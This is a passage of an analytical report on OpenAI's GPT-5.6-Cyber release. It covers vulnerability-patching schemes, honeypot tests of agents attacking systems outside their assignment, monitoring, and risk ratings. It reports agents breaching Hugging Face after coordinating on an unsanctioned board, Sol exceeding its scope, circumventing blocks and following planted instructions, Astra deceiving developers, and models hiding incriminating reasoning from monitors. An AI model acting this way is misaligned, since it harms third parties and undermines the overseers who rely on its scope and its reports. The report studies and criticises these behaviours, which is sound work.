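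The other part of OpenAI's response is Patch the Planet, under which OpenAI pays security researchers to work with open-source maintainers. The maintainers choose what kind of help they want. Engineers at Trail of Bits try to reproduce each finding, remove duplicates and correct severity ratings before maintainers see the findings. They also write and submit patches, but the maintainers decide what goes into their software. Participating projects get credits for OpenAI's models and a ChatGPT Pro subscription.

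This is a sensible remedy for the projects that receive it. More than 30 had signed up by June, including the programming languages Python and Go and the download tool cURL. But the world depends on thousands of open-source projects, and the scheme works because experts examine every finding by hand. Adding experts is much harder than adding AI agents. OpenAI's models also produce some of the extra reports, so maintainers might reasonably think OpenAI owes them this help.

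A flaw can remain dangerous after developers merge a fix. In an open-source project, anyone can read the change and work out what was wrong, as Sol did in Irregular's test. Producing patches faster therefore helps most when organizations can also install them quickly, which hospitals with old equipment often cannot do.

During safety tests of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's staff found a flaw in Firefox, and Mozilla fixed it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers attack popular software for prizes. OpenAI says the fix led five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox to withdraw, and nobody broke into the browser at the event. Those five teams may all have been relying on the same flaw.

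### Failed searches, false alarms and cost

OpenAI's accounts of flaws found in real software leave out the searches that found nothing. If the company had run 100 searches of V8 at $500 each and only one had found the compiler flaw, finding it would have cost $50,000. If the first search had found it, the cost would have been $500. The launch post is compatible with either figure, but a customer deciding whether to use the model would want to know which was closer to the truth.

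It also gives no number of false alarms for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI conceded in June that frontier models produce a "high volume of false positives". When it released Codex Security as a research preview in March, OpenAI said that false positives had fallen by more than 50% during testing, and findings with exaggerated severity by more than 90%. Without the starting rates, it is hard to know how many bad reports maintainers would still receive, since the false positive rate could have fallen from 80% to 39% or from 10% to 4%.

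OpenAI also does not say how many hours its researchers spent choosing the software, validating the V8 flaws and reporting them to Google. The model may have saved them months, or it may have produced a promising lead that took weeks to confirm. OpenAI could truthfully say in either case that the model had found the flaw.

The November report on Linux gives fuller figures. OpenAI's system identified 1,724 flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%, and human researchers reviewed the findings before reporting them. The run cost about $1.2 million at API prices, and *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) put the cost at roughly $1,280 per exploited flaw. Neither amount includes the researchers' wages or the maintainers' time. OpenAI has not published comparable figures for the more than 400 kernel flaws it attributed to GPT-5.6-Cyber.

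## Whether the model stays within its assignment

The skills that let GPT-5.6-Cyber find a flaw in Chrome could also let it break into a system that nobody asked it to attack. In its launch post, OpenAI said that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "from misuse or misalignment". Misuse means a person uses the model to attack a target without permission. Misalignment, in this setting, means the agent attacks something outside its assignment even though the user is honest.

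Suppose a bank's red team tells an agent to break into a test copy of the payment server. After six hours without success, the agent notices an old flaw in a backup server on the same network and breaks into that server because it might hold a useful password. The bank was entitled to use the model and had passed its identity check and signed the legal attestations, but none of this would have prevented the break-in.

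Refusals wouldn't have helped much either. A model can refuse a criminal's request for an attack, but the bank never asked anyone to attack the backup server, so there was no request to refuse. OpenAI's refusal test therefore gives almost no information about this risk, and measuring it takes a different kind of test.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A similar incident had already occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the incident centred on difficult problems from ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark.

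METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answer keys.

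On that account, the agents attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, because doing so might help them do well on a test, not out of hostility. A penetration test puts an agent in much the same position, with a goal, a difficult target and many other systems nearby.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI grouped its plans for preventing another under containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

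OpenAI said in the launch post that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, "nor are any other models planned for an upcoming release". The second half more naturally means that none of the models OpenAI was about to release had been involved. The Next Web took it to mean that OpenAI had no other releases planned, but the company released GPT-6 Astra 24 days later.

The Next Web also pointed out that the investigation was still open when OpenAI made this statement. Even if the statement is correct, it shows only that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not among the attackers. If the model wasn't running in those tests, it could not have taken part, so its absence is not evidence that it would have behaved better.

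### A test with a forbidden shortcut

After the break-in, OpenAI built a test called ExploitGym Honeypot around the same temptation. A honeypot is a deliberately vulnerable system set up to see who attacks it.

OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag (the secret that proves success) in a supporting service outside the assigned target. The service looks like real internal infrastructure. Breaking into it takes about as much effort as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems, so a model is unlikely to do it by accident. A well-behaved model should leave the service alone, however often it fails at its assignment.

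Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs, so a model that stays within bounds will almost always fail to solve it.

OpenAI published results for Sol and Astra in September. Riley reported the figures for the two specialist models when GPT-6 Cyber came out in November.

| Model | Runs with an out-of-bounds attack | Conditions | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | Maximum reasoning effort, no cyber safeguards | 3 September |
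| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | Maximum reasoning effort, no cyber safeguards | 3 September |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 5.51% | No deployment safety instructions | 5 November |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 0.07% | No deployment safety instructions | 5 November |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 0% | With deployment safety instructions | 5 November |

The gap between the two specialist models is far too large to be chance. GPT-6 Cyber's rate of 0.07% implies at least 1,334 graded runs, because even one violation in fewer runs would round to a higher rate. If OpenAI ran GPT-5.6-Cyber about as often, it counted more than 70 violations for that model and perhaps just one for GPT-6 Cyber.

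GPT-5.6-Cyber's violation rate in November was about a tenth of Sol's in September, but the two figures may not be comparable. OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests on 22 September, and the reasoning effort may have differed. The grading may have changed too. In September OpenAI counted "substantial" attacks on the planted services, whereas Riley describes any attack on them as a violation. The stricter rule would tend to raise GPT-5.6-Cyber's rate, so it can't explain why the rate is lower, but easier problems or less reasoning could. The cyber training could also explain part of the difference, since being willing to write exploits on request is different from tending to attack the wrong machine.

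The figure for GPT-5.6-Cyber appeared 87 days after the model's release, and until then approved customers were using the model without any published measurement of how often it left its assignment. OpenAI already had a version of the test by 3 September, when it published Sol's result, and it used the test again in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra and came out on 26 October. OpenAI had probably seen some evidence about GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, when it monitored the ExploitGym runs for misaligned behaviour, but the launch post did not report what that monitoring found.

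### What 5.51% means over many runs

A rate of 5.51% is about one run in 18, and security teams usually do more than one run. If each run has the same independent chance *p* of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Number of runs | At 5.51% | At 0.07% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.51% | 0.07% |
| 20 | 68% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 6.8% |

At GPT-5.6-Cyber's rate, a violation becomes more likely than not after 13 runs. At GPT-6 Cyber's rate, that takes about 990.

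The assumption of independence is doubtful. Suppose the test had 18 problems, and the model attacked the planted service every time on one and never on the other 17. The average violation rate would be 5.6%, but a customer who repeated one kind of job 20 times would see either 20 violations or none. Agents that can communicate are even less independent, because one can tell the others how to break in. The agents at OpenAI were communicating in July, and hundreds joined the same attack.

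### Would a customer see the same rate?

The rate at which the model left its assignment in testing probably doesn't match the rate in normal use, which could be much lower. OpenAI deliberately chose the hardest problems and put a solvable one beside them. Most real assignments are easier, and an agent that is making progress has less reason to look elsewhere. OpenAI warns that the September results describe test conditions without cyber safeguards, not normal use.

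Sol's results on the two kinds of test differed widely. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Sol redo the last step of each in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of them (0.135%), meaning something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. In the honeypot runs, Sol attacked the planted services 55.4% of the time. The tests count different things, and coding for OpenAI's staff differs from hacking, but nobody could have predicted one rate from the other.

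Other features of real work could raise a customer's rate. The September version of the test contained two planted services, while a company network may contain hundreds of badly maintained machines. A customer's description of the scope may also be vague or out of date. In the test, only an attack on a planted service counts as a violation, so an agent that avoids those services but crashes the assigned server or deletes its data might still pass.

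#### Safety instructions

OpenAI measured the 5.51% rate without deployment safety instructions, the standing directions a model gets when people use it. Riley reports a rate with the instructions only for GPT-6 Cyber. That result is not very informative, because GPT-6 Cyber had so few violations without the instructions that it could have scored zero with them even if they had no effect. If there were again about 1,334 runs, a score of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 0.2%.

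Results for other models leave a wide range of possibilities for how much more explicit instructions would help GPT-5.6-Cyber stay within its assignment. In simulated office work, Sol caused an unintended outcome in 18.8% of cases. The rate fell to 8.0% when OpenAI gave it a policy on when to ask for confirmation. The UK's AISI saw a much larger effect when it tested Astra on simulated hacking challenges. Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

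If instructions helped GPT-5.6-Cyber as much as the policy helped Sol, its violation rate would fall to about 2.3%, and the chance of at least one violation in 20 runs would be 38%. If they helped as much as the clearer scope helped Astra, the rate would be about 0.18% and the chance about 4%. These figures are only illustrations, but the difference between them would substantially change how a security team plans.

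#### Does the model recognise the trap?

OpenAI's models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI had another model search that reasoning for remarks about being tested. It found significantly more such remarks on the honeypot test than in simulated everyday work. Astra's remarks were mostly about whether the problem was intentionally impossible, while Sol's also covered how the honeypot had been set up.

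This could bias the result in either direction. A model that recognizes the bait may leave it alone, then attack a real server that looks less suspicious. Or it may attack because it has concluded that nothing in the environment is real, in which case the test exaggerates the danger. AISI ran into the second problem with Astra and was doing follow-up experiments to resolve it. It pointed out that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before attacking targets outside their scope. A model that believes it is in a simulation may therefore still attack real systems.

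### What the base model tends to do

GPT-5.6-Cyber began its specialist training with whatever habits Sol had at that point, though the training may have changed them. Several of these habits are directly relevant to security work.

OpenAI tested how models respond after auto-review in Codex blocks an action. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs. It nearly always retried a similar command, but in 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a badly configured set-up. Daybreak customers who use auto-review therefore have some reason to check its configuration before relying on it.

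Sol did much worse with barriers in the environment, such as an error message denying access. It looked for another way to do the forbidden thing in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had removed safeguards that would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts. A good penetration tester also needs this kind of persistence. But an agent should try to get around a "no access" message only on servers it is authorized to test, so it has to know which server it is on.

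OpenAI also looked for the kind of contact between agents that occurred in July. In 43% of a sample of honeypot runs, Sol speculated about other agents and the possibility of contacting them. In a separate test, OpenAI gave each model a browsing task and a simulated message board full of instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke such behaviour, so the percentages are not estimates for ordinary use, but they suggest that customers who run many agents at once should limit how the agents can communicate.

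A little evidence also comes from outside OpenAI. On 3 August, AISI told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the scope of a routine cyber evaluation that began on 25 July. It identified 19 such events, all in controlled networks built to resemble real ones. Two involved Sol, and 17 involved another developer's models. Unclear instructions about using the internet may have contributed. Without the number of runs for each model, these counts do not show that Sol was safer.

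Before GPT-5.6-Cyber existed, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of new AI models, read OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and concluded that Sol was too willing to override its users' restrictions and had "a lying problem". He considered this frightening in the long term and worrying in practice. OpenAI did not dispute the substance of the criticism. Micah Carroll, who works there, called the misalignment in agentic coding concerning, and Mowshowitz gave the company credit for drawing attention to it.

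In September, OpenAI said that models misbehave in coding work because they are overeager to finish the task and assume that an action is allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it. If GPT-5.6-Cyber shares that assumption, a list of permitted servers may not be enough, and a customer would do well to add that everything else is off limits.

### What OpenAI promised in August and what followed

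In its launch post, OpenAI promised improved monitoring "in the coming weeks" and said it was prioritizing alignment training and testing for its next Daybreak releases.

On 3 September, OpenAI began the promised monitoring for Astra, checking for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools for outside customers. The system is modelled on the one OpenAI uses internally and covers Astra's reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI announced the monitoring as part of Astra's release and did not say that it covered GPT-5.6-Cyber, so it has clearly kept its promise only for Astra.

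Monitoring a security agent is also harder than monitoring an office assistant. OpenAI found that an agent's actions alone are usually enough to reveal highly destructive behaviour. In a penetration test, however, a monitor can distinguish an authorized attack from an unauthorized one only if it is given the test's scope or if the agent's reasoning reveals the violation.

OpenAI reported that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating details. A monitor may therefore catch a larger share of violations by the Sol-based GPT-5.6-Cyber than by the Astra-based GPT-6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber would still be the safer model if it commits nearly 80 times fewer violations.

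OpenAI kept its promise about alignment training more convincingly. In November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber as a model trained to find exploitable flaws "while staying within the scope that researchers set". The fall from 5.51% to 0.07% is strong evidence that something worked, but the training may not explain the whole drop, because Astra had already scored zero on the September version.

Astra's record is also a reason not to read too much into a score near zero. In the AISI test described above, Astra went out of scope in 12% of runs when nobody had mentioned internet access. It attacked simulated open-source projects, sometimes inventing identities to deceive their developers. No real project was affected. AISI looked most closely at runs it had picked as more likely to go wrong. In those runs, Astra's reasoning always mentioned scope, but Astra often went ahead anyway. It frequently asked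 the user for permission, but sometimes continued after receiving only an automated reply.

OpenAI acknowledged in a note added to the system card on 9 September that an absence of failures in these tests does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. It also said that the honeypot result gives limited evidence about other tasks.

Red customers who are still waiting for GPT-6 Cyber do not benefit from its improvement. OpenAI announced wider access to GPT-5.6-Cyber on 5 November, the same day the 5.51% figure came out.

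## The risk rating and the decision to release

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, it rated the model's hacking ability High, but not Critical, under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own set of rules for dangerous capabilities. A model's rating determines which safeguards OpenAI needs and how early it needs them. OpenAI runs the tests, sets the rating and decides on the release, so outsiders have to judge the rating from the evidence the company publishes, and it published very little for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

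### What High and Critical mean

A model can reach the Critical threshold in either of two ways, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026):

- It can find unknown flaws and build working exploits of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human help.
- It can devise a new attack strategy against hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

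A hardened target is one whose owner has installed the updates, switched on the available defences and closed the easy ways in.

A model can meet the High threshold against weaker targets. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, a model is High if it removes a bottleneck to scaling cyberattacks. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI's August 2026 wording of Critical matches the 2025 version, so its definition of High has probably not changed either.

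A model that can break into a typical company's network by itself, using published flaws the company hasn't yet fixed, would probably be rated High. To be rated Critical, it would have to do something like break into many fully updated browsers, phones and servers through flaws it had discovered itself.

Neither definition includes a number. OpenAI has to decide how many systems count as "many" and which ones are hardened enough, so two careful people could rate the same results differently.

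OpenAI can release a High model once its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm, which the 2025 version defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model also needs adequate safeguards during development. This makes sense because a model that can hack well-defended systems could do damage before any customer has used it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

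OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of the practical difference. By mid-August, OpenAI required its new monitoring system whenever a model at least as capable as Sol used tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). When it concluded that Astra might be Critical, it extended the monitoring to everything Astra did with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so a higher rating can noticeably increase the computing power needed to work on a model.

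### Why OpenAI rated Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber High

In the July system card, OpenAI rated Sol below Critical because it could find flaws and parts of exploits but could not complete an autonomous attack on a hardened target in testing. A Critical rating requires either a functional exploit or a complete attack, so this finding supports the lower rating if the tests were good enough to show Sol's full capabilities.

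OpenAI also rated the other two GPT-5.6 models High, including Luna, the cheapest. The rating therefore covers a wide range of ability, from a general model like Luna to one trained specifically to write exploits.

OpenAI's first model rated High was GPT-5.3-Codex, although some press coverage gave that distinction to GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the first High-rated release to February, about six months before GPT-5.6-Cyber, and Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* reports that Altman announced it on 5 February. In March, OpenAI extended its safeguards to GPT-5.4, which AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* describes as the first general-purpose model with protections for High cyber capability.

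In the launch post, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber improved on Sol in some of the specialized tasks it was trained for, "but not sufficiently to reach our Critical threshold". OpenAI gives no scores for this assessment and does not say how close the model came. The benchmark results fit the conclusion, since Sol still did better on two of the four tests.

The flaws that GPT-5.6-Cyber found in real software make the rating harder to judge. On 1 September, OpenAI described its evidence for rating Astra Critical. Some of that evidence resembles what OpenAI had credited to GPT-5.6-Cyber three weeks earlier.

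| Target | GPT-5.6-Cyber, rated High | Astra, rated Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Two V8 flaws that together escape the V8 sandbox, but not the browser's outer sandbox | A full chain that escapes the browser's sandbox and runs commands on the computer |
| Operating system | A chain that gives an untrusted phone app greater rights; more than 400 flaws in a kernel | A chain that gives an ordinary user full administrator's rights |
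| Database | Three critical flaws, including a way to run code remotely | None described |

The browser results differ clearly, because only Astra's chain took over the computer, but the operating-system results are much closer. Human help may have been the deciding factor, because the first route to Critical requires a model to work without human help. But OpenAI does not say how much its researchers contributed in either case, and it calls the Astra assessments "expert-led".

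OpenAI also had benchmark results for Astra, including a perfect score on the public version of ExploitBench. In a newer test with 20 recent V8 flaws, Astra found and used two zero-days that were not part of the assignment. The High rating for GPT-5.6-Cyber is plausible, but OpenAI has not published enough for anyone to reconstruct it.

A model rated High may also be able to help break into a real company. According to Fortune (2026), Sol was involved in the Hugging Face breach, along with an unreleased model that played a key role and that OpenAI has since deactivated. This doesn't prove that Sol should have been rated Critical, because hundreds of agents took part, the unreleased model may have done the hardest work, and Hugging Face's systems may not count as hardened. But when OpenAI restated Sol's High rating on 7 August, it didn't discuss whether the breach affected the rating.

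### Had Astra reached Critical in August?

On Friday 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra, though it had not concluded that the model was Critical. It had reached this position the night before, based on several days of internal testing and expert assessments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also used the words "cannot rule out".

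By Monday, Axios was reporting in its article on GPT-5.6-Cyber that Astra had "reached critical hacking abilities", which went beyond OpenAI's statement. OpenAI did not confirm the critical rating until three weeks later.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position or action |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out that Astra is Critical; pauses work on Astra that does not meet new security requirements |
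| 10 August | Releases GPT-5.6-Cyber, rated High |
| 18 August | Describes preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold |
| 28 August | Restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Concludes that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September | Releases Astra |
| 5 November | Releases GPT-6 Cyber, rated Critical |

OpenAI was being cautious when it slowed work on a model that only might have crossed the threshold. But the rating was only one reason for the delay. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to secure its research systems. It is hard to know how long either reason alone would have delayed Astra.

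### Was it inconsistent to release GPT-5.6-Cyber?

OpenAI held back Astra on a Friday and released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer requests, the following Monday. The Next Web argued that this apparent reversal was consistent because the Preparedness Framework restricts models based on their capability rather than on who can use them. By that argument, Astra had to wait because it might be Critical, while GPT-5.6-Cyber could be released because OpenAI had found that it was not Critical.

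This is a good answer to the narrow criticism, because OpenAI applied the same threshold to both models and the framework does not forbid releasing a model rated High.

The framework covers safeguards as well as capability. OpenAI needs enough safeguards, such as refusals, filters and identity checks, before it releases a High model. Training GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less removed part of the protection that had helped make Sol acceptable. The release is consistent with the framework only if customer vetting and any other remaining safeguards make up for the loss.

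In the July system card, OpenAI argued that an attacker using Sol has to complete a chain of steps to cause severe harm, and that Sol's safeguards put barriers throughout the chain. The refusal test suggests that one of those barriers, the model's own refusals, is nearly gone in GPT-5.6-Cyber, so vetting has to work very well to replace it.

OpenAI also argued for giving many people access to Sol because the GPT-5.6 models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, which gave defenders a head start. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6-Cyber, because OpenAI trained it to get better at exploitation. Restricting the model to a smaller group is a reasonable response, but the group may still be too large or the vetting too weak.

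OpenAI publicly concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risks for Sol in July and Astra in September. In the launch post for GPT-5.6-Cyber, it listed the access controls, acknowledged the added risks and argued that defenders need the model anyway, but did not state that conclusion. The decision to release depends on that judgement. OpenAI may well have assessed the safeguards internally, but it gave only the capability rating.

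OpenAI also required stricter precautions of its own staff than of its customers. On 18 August, eight days after the release, it said it required its strictest security safeguards for internal work involving "Astra or cyber models". It only advised customers using GPT-5.6-Cyber to isolate it. Part of this difference is justified, because OpenAI's training runs can involve far more agents than a typical customer's job. But an agent that can break out of a badly isolated machine at OpenAI could also break out of one at a customer such as a bank.

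OpenAI also said retrospective tests showed that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. This is less reassuring for Daybreak customers, who join the programme partly to have some of those safeguards relaxed.

### The system card that OpenAI promised

OpenAI said in its August launch post that it would publish a system card for GPT-5.6-Cyber with more test results. As of early December, it does not appear to have done so.

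GPT-5.6-Cyber had only a few paragraphs in a launch post instead of a system card. The omission is odd because OpenAI published a card that same week for a much less sensitive release, the 6 August update to Sol and Luna in ChatGPT. In that card, OpenAI covered the two models' risk ratings and explained that it had tested their capabilities at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI also linked to a system card when it announced GPT-6 Cyber in November.

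Several things about GPT-5.6-Cyber therefore remain undisclosed:

- the tests and scores behind its High rating, and how far it was from Critical
- how often it refuses requests that it should refuse, including those from users who lie about having permission
- how well the model and its remaining safeguards resist jailbreaks
- whether any outside organisation tested it before release
- why OpenAI considered the safeguards sufficient

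OpenAI reported using more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, but has not said whether it did anything similar for GPT-5.6-Cyber. In November, Riley reported one important result, GPT-5.6-Cyber's rate of out-of-bounds attacks, in an article about its successor. That result concerns the model's behaviour and does not explain its capability rating.

There is also no public evidence that the US government tested or approved GPT-5.6-Cyber before its August release. The launch post does not mention government testing or approval. By contrast, Sol went first to 20 government-approved partners in June, according to The Next Web, and OpenAI promised on 7 August to work with government agencies on testing Astra. CNBC reported that the White House must approve Daybreak's partner list, but that approval concerns who gets access, not how OpenAI rated the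 model.

### What a Critical rating has changed

Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating, and two days after it confirmed one. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. OpenAI can therefore release a model rated Critical once it decides that the safeguards are good enough.

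Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and added monitoring that can stop an agent in the middle of a task. It warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol.

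OpenAI made better refusals part of its argument for releasing Astra. That argument is harder to apply to GPT-6 Cyber, because OpenAI trains its Cyber models to refuse less on certain dual-use tasks. It therefore has to rely more on vetting, monitoring and training the model to stay within its assignment. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that OpenAI also limited the first release to a select group of Daybreak Red customers.

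Three months after the August decisions, OpenAI released a permissive cyber model that was rated Critical. This weakens The Next Web's explanation of those decisions, because in August it seemed that OpenAI could release such a model only because it was not Critical. The Critical rating affected the later model's safeguards and the size of its first group of users, but OpenAI still released it to customers.

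A reasonable argument for this policy is that withholding every Critical model would deny defenders the best tools, while attackers might eventually get similar ones from a less careful developer. But OpenAI decides for itself when its safeguards are sufficient, and it makes money if it decides that they are. Shao reported that OpenAI sees security customers as an important route to more business sales, in a market for AI security that the research firm Gartner expects to reach $51.3 billion this year, nearly double last year's figure. OpenAI did accept costly delays to Astra, which is evidence that it takes the threshold seriously, but an outside body with the power to delay a release would provide a stronger check.

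It is also unclear how well the Critical rating will distinguish between more capable models. Riley reported that neither Astra nor GPT-6 Cyber got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges. Their ratings are consistent with this result because a model needs to meet only one of the two conditions, and OpenAI had seen Astra build exploits for a hardened browser and operating system. But Critical is the framework's highest level, so a later model that gets past those targets would receive the same rating as Astra and GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework to better reflect the capabilities of future models.
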